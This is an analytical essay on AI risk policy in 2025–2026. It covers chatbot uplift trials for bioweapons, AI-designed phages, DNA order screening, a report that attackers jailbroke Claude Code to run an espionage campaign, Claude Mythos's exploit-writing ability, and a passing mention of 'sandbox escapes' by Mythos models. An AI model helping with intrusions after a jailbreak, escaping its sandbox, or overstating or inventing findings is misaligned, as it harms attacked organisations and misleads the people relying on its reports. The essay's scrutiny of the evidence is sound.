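People draw different policy conclusions from the trial depending on why they think the chatbots helped so little. One explanation is that participants lacked tacit knowledge. If so, better chatbot answers will not make many more people capable of an attack, and governments can worry less about what chatbots explain. The participants' preference for YouTube fits this explanation, since a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

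Brent and McKelvey of RAND had warned against relying on that argument before the trial began, saying that safety assessments based on tacit knowledge gave false reassurance. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak made a fuller case in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026). They object that the term covers very different abilities. Someone can learn to handle liquids or follow a procedure in weeks, while working out why an unfamiliar experiment failed can take years. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. They point to the many people who have these skills, including about 131,500 who earned US degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022.

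The distinction is useful, and the trial partly supports it. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it relies on skills that people usually learn from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group managed it without a teacher or a chatbot. But about 94% of participants did not complete the core sequence in eight weeks. The number of biology graduates also reflects how many people can learn with teachers, rather than alone. Inexperience slows people down, although a patient person might overcome it with more practice than the trial allowed.

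Jia and colleagues work at SecureBio, and Nelly Mak also took part in the reanalysis. SecureBio had a public position on the question that its reanalysis examined. That position does not affect the count from the notebooks, but it might have affected the choice of task.

A second possible explanation is that mid-2025 models were too weak. Rodriguez and colleagues reported that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes in the transcripts and handled badly worded questions better. They concluded that a new trial could find greater uplift. This is plausible, and a reason not to base rules for current models on a null result from older ones. But better advice removes only one source of failure. The forecasters expected little change. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of people with chatbots would succeed in a 2026 repeat.

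Supporters of this reading use it to argue for regular testing. The commentary for METR proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker written tests of each new model in between. It argues that trained staff are harder to find than money. It also notes that the plan works only if a company can still tighten its safeguards when a trial finds a problem, and a company that has released a model's weights cannot take them back.

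A third interpretation is that novices were the wrong people to test. Trained scientists can recognise bad advice, ask better questions and carry out the work, so even modest help might matter more to them. OpenAI's 2024 study offered tentative support for this, since accuracy rose more for experts than for students. But experts also need less help, and no public laboratory trial of comparable size has tested them. According to METR's commentary, such a trial would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

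Policy debates have nevertheless continued to focus on less skilled attackers. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts. About 70% thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. They saw lower barriers for less skilled people and states as the main danger. The survey is evidence of what informed people believe, and it shows that the trial had not settled the matter for them.

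Anthropic has moved towards the third reading. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that the company said its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so it had aimed their safeguards mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. The company said it could no longer give the same assurance about its 2026 models and now restricted a wide range of biological questions.

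The later restrictions apply the same precautionary standard as those of 2025, but they hinder more legitimate research because a filter covering much of dual-use biology affects many more scientists than one aimed at known weapons. There is also less public evidence on how much AI helps trained scientists do dangerous work than on how much it helps novices. Anthropic may have better unpublished evidence, but outsiders cannot judge whether the broader limits are proportionate. The null result in novices does not show whether they are, since it concerns different people and older models.

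### Five cases from actual use

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic added a different kind of evidence. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, five of which concerned biology. In two, according to Bettelheim and Owens, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses. One had asked Claude to help write a grant application. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that other cases involved toxins that cannot spread from person to person.

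The cases involved real users, so they avoid the problem of using students as stand-ins for attackers. They suggest that at least some people who seek risky help are trained scientists, which supports the third reading of the Active Site trial. But the cases do not measure uplift, because they include no comparison with scientists who lacked Claude and because Anthropic blocked the work it had identified. Five cases that the company chose because they were notable also cannot show how common such requests are.

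It is also unclear whether these people wanted to cause harm. Gain-of-function research can help with vaccines, and a request for a grant application looks much the same whatever its purpose. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims. It did say they had evaded its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. This is a better reason for suspicion than the subject of the research alone, but outsiders cannot check Anthropic's claim.

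According to Bettelheim and Owens, Anthropic saw the cases as a sign of substantial dual-use research linked to states of concern, not as a sign that an attack with Claude's help was close. Anthropic argued that companies would need to verify which users and institutions were legitimate.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban superintelligent AI, used the same cases to argue against relying on voluntary safeguards. According to Common Dreams, he said the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". Nobody has shown that the five projects were weapons programmes, so his description overstates the evidence. His point about oversight is stronger. The public knows about these cases only because Anthropic chose to look for them and publish what it found, and another company might do neither.

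### Newer tests

No one seems to have publicly repeated the Active Site trial with 2026 models by early December 2026. Recent tests have mostly measured what models can do without a human novice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November, introduced 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) describes another test, of how much of a simulated laboratory project OpenAI's newest flagship model could complete alone.

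Tests of whether a model can interpret a failed experiment address one of the weaknesses the reanalysis identified, because a model with this ability may give a novice better advice. They cannot show whether the novice would understand the advice or carry it out correctly.

Automation could make a novice's manual skill less important. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built a laboratory in which AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and operate the equipment. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) points out that the system still depends on human expertise. People built the laboratory, prepared the materials, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The person making the request may not need those skills, but someone else does. The Shanghai team did not measure how much such a laboratory would help a novice.

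## AI-designed viruses and the screening of DNA orders

The chatbot trials measured whether AI could help beginners with known laboratory work. A separate fear is that AI will design new viruses. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) reported the first complete virus genomes written by AI. The paper appeared online in September 2025 and in *Science* on 6 August 2026.

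The viruses were bacteriophages, or phages, which infect only bacteria. The group used Evo 1 and Evo 2, models that learn patterns from DNA much as chatbots learn them from text. It trained them further on about 15,000 genomes from one family of phages and steered them towards ΦX174, a small, harmless phage that biologists have studied for decades. The group picked 302 of the thousands of designs and built 285, of which 16 (5.6%) were viable.

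Only nine of the 16 phages matched their designs exactly. The other seven picked up small changes while the group was making them. In four of those, the changes brought the phage closer to its nearest natural relative, and some of the changes were essential for the phage to work.

The intended use is medical. Doctors can treat some bacterial infections with phages, but bacteria evolve resistance. A mixture of the 16 phages and ΦX174 overcame two resistant strains of bacteria, while a similar mixture of natural phages failed against both.

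### Whether the viruses were novel

Much of the press coverage presented the phages as unlike anything in nature. Axios' *Now AI can create new viruses* (2026) called them the first AI-made organism never seen in nature and raised a "nightmare scenario" of unstoppable pathogens. Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses* reported that they might qualify as new species. The preprint's title, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, included the word "novel", but the title published in *Science* did not.

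On 3 December 2026, the pseudonymous blogger eukaryote, who has academic training in phages, disputed the word "novel" in a post titled *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026). The post compares the work to training a chatbot on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then asking it for a long poem about a man who kills an albatross, starting with Coleridge's first line. If the chatbot produces a reworded *Mariner*, it has shown that it knows that poem, which is a much smaller achievement than writing poetry. The numbers come from the study, whose data included 134 variants of ΦX174.

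One writer who had been alarmed by the preprint had already reached a similar view. In a correction to the LessWrong post *guess i was wrong about aixbio risks*, the writer admits missing that all the genomes were more than 90% similar to known phages and calls the original argument "basically totally wrong".

The disagreement is over what counts as novel; nobody disputes the experimental results. The simplest of several measures compares each genome with its closest known natural relative. For the 16 phages, the similarity ranged from 93.2% to 98.8%. Some guidelines treat a phage as a new species if it is less than 95% similar to any known one, so at least one of the 16 would qualify. However, that threshold is a convention for classifying phages, and a phage just below it may behave much like its relatives.

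Another way is to compare the AI designs with what nature or ordinary laboratory methods produce. King and colleagues compared their phages with 39 variants of ΦX174 that had evolved in a laboratory for 180 days, or about 13,000 generations, and with 16 related phages collected around the United States. The AI designs differed more from known genomes than either group did. Thirteen of the designs contained mutations that the researchers could not trace to any known natural sequence, which would be unlikely if the model had only memorised ΦX174.

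One phage also used a packaging protein from a distant relative. Earlier experiments had found that putting this protein into ΦX174 made the virus unviable, but it worked in the new phage because of differences elsewhere in the genome. Brian Hie, the senior researcher, stressed that the model had written each genome from start to finish. "We didn't add anything," he said in a statement quoted by Scientific American.

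The group's best evidence that the model had learned something useful is the survival rate of its designs. In ΦX174, about 20% of mutations that change a protein are lethal. If mutations act independently, a genome with *n* of them should survive with probability 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 0.1% for 30 mutations. But 11 of the 42 designs with 25 to 50 such mutations worked (26%), so the model was clearly much better than chance at choosing changes that a phage could tolerate.

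But random mutation is an easy standard to beat. The model had trained on thousands of genomes from which natural selection had already removed most of the fatal changes, and much simpler software could use the same information. Scientists who reviewed the preprint on PREreview made this criticism in 2025. They praised the laboratory work but wrote that the designs seemed to stay close to natural sequences, and they asked for comparisons with simpler methods, such as a genome built from the most common letter at each position. Without such comparisons, the study shows that the AI method works but not how much the AI adds.

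The failed designs also support the sceptics. The 16 working phages each had 14 to 51 protein-changing mutations compared with their nearest natural relatives, while most of the failed designs had far more. Designs closer to a natural genome were more likely to work. The working phages are therefore new variants of a known virus, though at least one is distant enough to count as a new species under a common rule. They are not evidence that AI can design a working virus unlike any that exists.

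People who doubt that the research is novel may still worry about it. eukaryote wants this kind of work to stop before it produces something novel. In a commentary published with the study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University accepted that AI could now compose viral genomes and warned that "the governance to safely steer it" does not exist, according to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*. They wrote that nobody should use such methods to generate pathogens that infect humans, animals or plants.

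Evo 2's developers left viruses of that kind out of its training data, and King and colleagues report that this prevents the original model from designing them. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that users can undo such protections, as some did with Llama 2, and Evo's developers cannot recall weights they have already published. Inglesby and Hanke therefore focused on a later step, the ordering of synthetic DNA. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that they called for the law to require screening of these orders.

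### How suppliers screen orders

A virus designed on a computer is only a text file until someone makes its DNA. Most laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, although some now own benchtop synthesizers, which make it on site. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with databases of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also check who the customer is and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA. If an order raises concern, staff can question the customer, refuse the order or report it.

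The novelty dispute matters for screening because the software also works largely by similarity. It is likely to flag a close variant of a listed virus but may miss a harmful sequence unlike anything on the list. CSIS counts 63 agents and toxins on the main US list and about 150 once export controls are included. It argues that such lists will fail when AI can design a dangerous organism that is on neither, but says this is well beyond current systems. If the sceptics are right about the phages, list-based screening will remain useful for longer than the headlines suggested.

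There is already some evidence that DNA screening has weaknesses. In October 2025, a study by Microsoft researchers, covered by Live Science, reported that some AI-redesigned sequences for toxic molecules had passed screening, and fixes followed.

An earlier test had found a more basic problem, unrelated to AI design. In 2024, Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT reported that, with the FBI's approval, it had ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 had shipped them. Industry representatives replied that the buyer was a legitimate biosecurity organisation, which suppliers are supposed to serve. This objection is partly right, because the test could not show how the companies would have treated a suspicious stranger. But a supplier can make a sound decision about a customer only if it has noticed what the customer is buying, and the shipments alone do not show that the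 suppliers had noticed.

### US rules from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the White House published a framework for the screening condition in Biden's AI order. Suppliers were to screen orders and report suspicious ones, but the system relied largely on their word that they did. When Trump renewed the condition in May 2025, he called for a revised framework with better enforcement.

The revision was due in August 2025 but came out 15 months late, on 5 November 2026, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. In the meantime, suppliers and universities had a framework that the government had already said it would replace. Trump ordered the revision four months before the preprint of the phage study appeared, so the study cannot have prompted it.

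Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers and report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

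New benchtop machines must not run any job that verified screening software has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. NIST will also test suppliers and their software itself, which should provide better evidence than a single outside experiment like the one in 2024. Buyers who break the rules face the same funding penalties as under the July policy on pathogen research, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

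Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Science* news report. He doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Esvelt also welcomed the policy but thought some of its key wording was too vague to stop a determined buyer. Gigi Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins biosecurity expert who had criticised the July funding rules, pointed out that laboratories already own many benchtop machines that the policy does not cover. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the old machines back, but does not require them to.

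The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. Suppliers that serve both federal and private customers may screen everyone, but NTI notes that they are not required to, and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. CSET's objection to the 2023 order still applies, because the rules will affect a lone attacker only if suppliers apply the same checks to all their customers.

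Only Congress can close that gap fully. Each chamber has a bipartisan screening bill (S. 3741 and H.R. 10197), and NTI wants Congress to merge them into one law that covers every supplier selling to American or foreign customers. Harvard's Belfer Center also recommends screening private orders. Major US suppliers support a law for the whole market, which makes commercial sense because companies that screen orders now compete with others that don't. A law would also be harder for the next president to replace than an executive policy.

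### Whether screening depends on the AI evidence

Supporters of screening can argue that it is worth having whether or not AI is dangerous. People need DNA to make a virus whether they design it with AI or copy it from a published paper. According to CSIS, two Canadian scientists recreated the extinct horsepox virus in 2017 for about $100,000, using DNA fragments ordered from a company. They did this years before ChatGPT and were trying to improve vaccines and cancer treatments. Their work showed that mail-order DNA could bring back a virus, which remains true despite the weak 2023 chatbot exercises and the argument over the phages.

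The political record fits this argument fairly well, since the screening condition outlived Biden's order and the reporting rule for AI models did not. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the momentum for screening to a rare agreement between the parties on national security, industry support for formal requirements, and biosecurity incidents. None of these depends on settling how well AI can design a virus.

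AI can still make screening more or less useful. If chatbots enable more people to use dangerous DNA, controlling who can buy it becomes more important. If design tools become able to produce harmful sequences unlike any on a screening list, current screening will catch fewer of them. Arguments about AI are therefore relevant to how sophisticated screening software should be and how much to spend on it. NTI wants Congress to have NIST test the software against AI-designed sequences, which would replace some speculation with measurements.

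Suppliers and critics also disagree about how often screening works, and the 1918 test did not settle the matter. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out targets for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio: by 2030, more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want legitimate customers to keep cheap and easy access to DNA. Gronvall objects more broadly that scientists can alter existing organisms without ordering a whole genome. She therefore considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against a natural outbreak.

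The revised rules took 18 months from Trump's order, even though both parties and much of the industry supported screening. The same order included a ban on funding dangerous pathogen experiments, a far more contentious policy that also came out late. The public record does not show whether arguments over the ban delayed the screening rules. Doubts about AI are an unlikely cause, because the administration's own AI Action Plan supported screening.

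## Reports of AI hacking ability, November 2025 to June 2026

The studies of biological risk had to use stand-ins such as written plans and harmless microbes, but evidence about hacking can be more direct, such as a real break-in or a flaw in real software that the software's developers can check. Anthropic published evidence of both kinds, in November 2025 and April 2026, and critics disputed both.

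### The espionage report of November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had jailbroken Claude, meaning they got it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. They targeted about 30 organisations (technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies) and got into a handful of them.

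Anthropic claimed that AI had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimated that each campaign needed perhaps four to six such decisions. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic said it had based the percentage on the speed, volume and pattern of the attackers' requests, but it did not publish the data or explain what counted as a unit of work. The unit matters because people put in very few of the hours but made most of the important decisions, including whom to attack and what to steal.

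Anthropic also published facts that made the operation look less impressive. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results. The attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its online summary, which had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second. The correct figure was thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

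Security researchers complained mainly that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints. Reports of this kind usually include them so that other organisations can check whether the same intruders have attacked them. One specialist, who goes by djnn, wrote that "not a whole lot of the information is verifiable", according to The Stack, a technology news site. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had published such indicators in a report on another group that it believed was using AI.

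Anthropic could see only what the attackers did through Claude, and it said it had shared information with the authorities and the affected organisations. That may explain some of the gaps in its account, but not why it didn't name the open-source tools.

### Murphy, LeCun and the outside experts

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, responded to the report by calling for tougher regulation of AI. Yann LeCun, still at Meta, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies that lobbied for them. LeCun accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* notes that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had made a similar charge.

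LeCun disputed Anthropic's motives, but he had a possible motive of his own because Meta's Llama models were open. Murphy treated Anthropic's account as a basis for legislation, although nobody outside the company could fully check it.

Academics without an obvious stake in the argument were more measured. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible but thought the account was probably overstated. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubted the 90% figure and described the operation as a hybrid, with AI coordinating the work under human direction. She thought existing software and scripts could have been similarly efficient. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but worried that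 AI had largely coordinated them.

Most of these experts thought the danger was much the same whether AI did 50% or 90% of the work. They were probably right, but neither percentage measures uplift. To measure it, Anthropic would have needed to estimate how many organisations the group could have broken into with its usual tools. Mitrokotsa's objection suggests it might have been nearly as many. The report is therefore weak evidence of how much AI agents added, though it is good evidence that attackers were using them in real operations.

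### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's second claim was about a model's abilities rather than its use in attacks. On 7 April 2026, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

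A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code that uses it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares an exploit to a lockpick made for a flaw in a lock's design. Mythos stood out most at writing exploits. Anthropic gave its previous best model, Opus 4.6, a set of known vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and the model produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos produced them 181 times.

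Carlini and colleagues also said they had found thousands more vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the two most serious ratings. People had checked only a small share of them. Professional reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they had reviewed, and were within one level in 98%. The estimate of thousands assumed that the remaining reports were about as good, but the 198 were not a random sample, because Anthropic sent the most severe findings to reviewers first.

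More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the withheld reports. Outsiders could later use these to confirm that Anthropic had not altered a report since April, but not to judge how serious the flaw was.

For the same reason, Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software before others had similar models. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, more than about its ability to find them.

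The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve a year earlier. AISI also had Mythos attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task estimated to take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

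These results came from an organisation that was not selling the model, and they confirmed a real advance. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed the simulated company network in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement could be due to chance. But the new version also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

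### What AISLE's small models were given

The most widely cited challenge came from AISLE, a company that builds its own AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort described giving eight small, cheap models some of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models recognised the most prominent flaw, which was in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest model cost 11 cents per million tokens (the pieces of text that models process). Several well-known commentators cited the result as evidence that Anthropic had greatly exaggerated.

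However, AISLE had made the task much easier. Mythos had started with a whole program and a short instruction to find a vulnerability, whereas AISLE's staff gave the models only the faulty piece of code, with an explanation of what it did and, in some tests, a hint about what to consider. Even with this help, only one of the eight small models identified the full OpenBSD flaw, and another labeled the code secure.

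A critic then pointed out that one of the small models also reported a flaw in FreeBSD's code after the developers had fixed it. In response, AISLE ran six models three times each on the old and the repaired code and published the results. All six found the flaw in the old code every time, but only one classified the repaired code as safe every time, and three classified it as vulnerable every time.

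A model that calls everything vulnerable will never miss a flaw. Suppose a program has 10,000 pieces of code, ten of them faulty, and a model flags all ten but also flags half of the safe ones. It will produce 5,005 warnings, of which about one in 500 is real. Recognising a flaw that someone has already isolated is therefore much easier than finding it in a whole program. Writing an exploit is harder still. AISLE's models discussed how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, but none proposed the method Mythos had used to overcome the main practical obstacle, and AISLE did not try to build a working attack.

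Fort acknowledged most of these limits and did not deny that Mythos was very capable. He claimed that finding flaws depended more on the system around a model than on the model itself, a conclusion that suited a company selling such a system. AISLE later produced better evidence for this claim. Its *System Over Model* reports that a simple scanner using small models found the FreeBSD flaw while searching the entire codebase, without being told where to look. The scanner also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed.

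AISLE therefore made a good case that others besides Anthropic could use AI to find serious flaws. This case did not undermine the main reason for restricting Mythos, which was the model's ability to write exploits.

### False alarms and the May verdict

Heidy Khlaaf, an expert in AI and cybersecurity, raised the question of false positives, which are reports of flaws that turn out not to be real. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus recommended her critique and bet that the model was "probably not as bad as they say", although he had not been able to use it.

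Khlaaf's question was reasonable because the 89% figure measured agreement about severity, not the rate of false alarms. Anthropic had a partial answer. Most of the flaws it described were memory-handling errors, and automatic tools can confirm many of these by making the program crash. This works less well for other kinds of flaw, and a crash does not show that an attacker could do anything useful.

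By May, many people in the industry thought governments had overreacted. On 20 May, Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) described a wide gap between security professionals and policymakers. Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, called Mythos a real technical advance but said the response went beyond what anyone knew about the model's practical effects. A researcher with early access to Mythos said AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years", and that the hard part was checking and fixing them.

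The article also contained evidence for the other side. The same researcher said that Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, which made it easier to use. On 11 May Google had announced the first known case of a major crime group using AI to discover an unknown flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a mass scale. The Reuters headline reasonably described the first month, when few people had access to Mythos, but that was too early to judge what would happen once such models spread.

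### The order of 2 June 2026

The White House was considering rules by early May. Some officials publicly compared their plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects". The delay reportedly followed calls from technology executives and from Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

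On 2 June, Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The first of its two main parts concerns new models. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary system under which developers could give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other selected partners received them. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

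The second part, on defence, required agencies to strengthen their own systems and help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools. It also gave them 30 days to set up a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from industry, to check reported software flaws and coordinate the fixes.

The signed order was very close to the draft that Trump had postponed. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes: the Commerce Secretary gained a role in consultations, and the early access period fell from 90 days to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted only 14 days.

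Mythos probably prompted the order, although the order does not name it. The White House took up the subject within weeks of the announcement, and the order covers models based on their hacking ability, which Anthropic had warned about. The dispute over Mythos is a less likely explanation for the changes. The postponement came one day after the Reuters article, but reports attributed it to lobbying. If officials had shelved the draft because they doubted the threat, they would probably not have brought it back almost intact 12 days later.

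It is also hard to call the order an overreaction, since it placed no binding duty on AI companies. The directive that led to Fable 5's recall that same month was much more forceful.

### How many of the flaws were real

Later reviews answered Khlaaf's question better. On 22 May, two days after the Reuters article, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported the first large set of results, mostly from six outside security firms. In November, two open-source maintainers described reports they had received from Anthropic's new scanning service.

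| Reports | Who judged them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 198 checked by April | Contractors for Anthropic | Exact agreement on severity in 89% |
| 1,752 that Mythos rated high or critical, May | Mostly six outside firms | 90.6% real; 62.4% real and of high or critical severity |
| 34 sent to curl, November | curl's maintainer | 19 not vulnerabilities, 6 of low severity, 9 undecided |
| 372 sent to radare2, autumn | radare2's maintainer | No false positives noticed |

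The May results show that the model had rated many flaws too highly. Reviewers rated only 69% of the 1,587 real flaws as high or critical, so the earlier figure of 89% was a poor guide. But the claim of thousands of serious flaws held up fairly well. Mythos had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical, and if 62.4% of those ratings are right, the true number is nearly 3,900. This estimate assumes that the unchecked flaws resemble those that reviewers checked.

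Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, rejected more than half of the reports he assessed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). But the maintainer of the program-analysis tool radare2, who writes as pancake, could reproduce every report, according to his *Myths in R2Land* (2026). He had already fixed the bugs that an OpenAI tool found earlier in the year, and Mythos still found many more.

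One likely reason for the difference is that other AI tools, including AISLE's, had already searched curl thoroughly, so fewer real flaws were left. Maintainers may also disagree about which bugs count as vulnerabilities. The 90.6% figure from May does not necessarily apply to every project.

### How many were fixed

Repairs were much slower. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger probably misses some repairs, since VulnCheck had traced 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic.

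VulnCheck compared 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, a ratio that understates what Glasswing achieved. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines those findings as candidates, meaning every crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Maintainers cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them. The comparison also leaves out what Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

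VulnCheck's criticism of the pace is harder to answer. Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. In October the company said it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand. It had also begun sending unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which left these maintainers, often volunteers, to sort real flaws from false ones. The researcher quoted by Reuters in May was right that finding flaws was no longer the hard part. The clearinghouse in the June order addresses this problem more directly than early government access to new models does.

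### Attacks through autumn 2026

Public data on attacks do not show the surge in hacking that some people feared in April. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 vulnerabilities it traced to Anthropic. Brinqa, a security vendor, reported record numbers of newly discovered flaws in September but no rise in the number that attackers were exploiting.

Neither figure is a good measure of the danger from AI. Anthropic privately reported the flaws it had found so that developers could fix them before attackers learned of them, so if the programme succeeded, there would be few attacks on those flaws. Criminals with their own AI tools would look for other flaws, and investigators often could not tell whether AI had helped to find them. Google's case in May shows that at least one group had started using AI to look for flaws.

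Businesses had also responded to the warning. *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) reports widespread but uneven changes in how they deal with software flaws. The figures are not enough to tell whether those changes and the limits on access prevented some attacks or whether there were few to prevent.

The May verdict was therefore right about the immediate effect, but later evidence has weakened it as a judgment of the technology. Outside reviewers have since confirmed more than a thousand serious flaws, and Mythos has completed both of AISI's simulated attacks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also exceeded the institute's forecast of how fast hacking ability would grow. This supports AISLE's view that Anthropic had no lasting monopoly, but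 it also makes the warning more serious, because one company restricting its model offers little protection once others can build something similar. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, which the company said was still better at finding vulnerabilities.

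## The recall of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Ten days after President Trump signed his voluntary order on AI, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power to restrict two new Anthropic models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

### From release to shutdown

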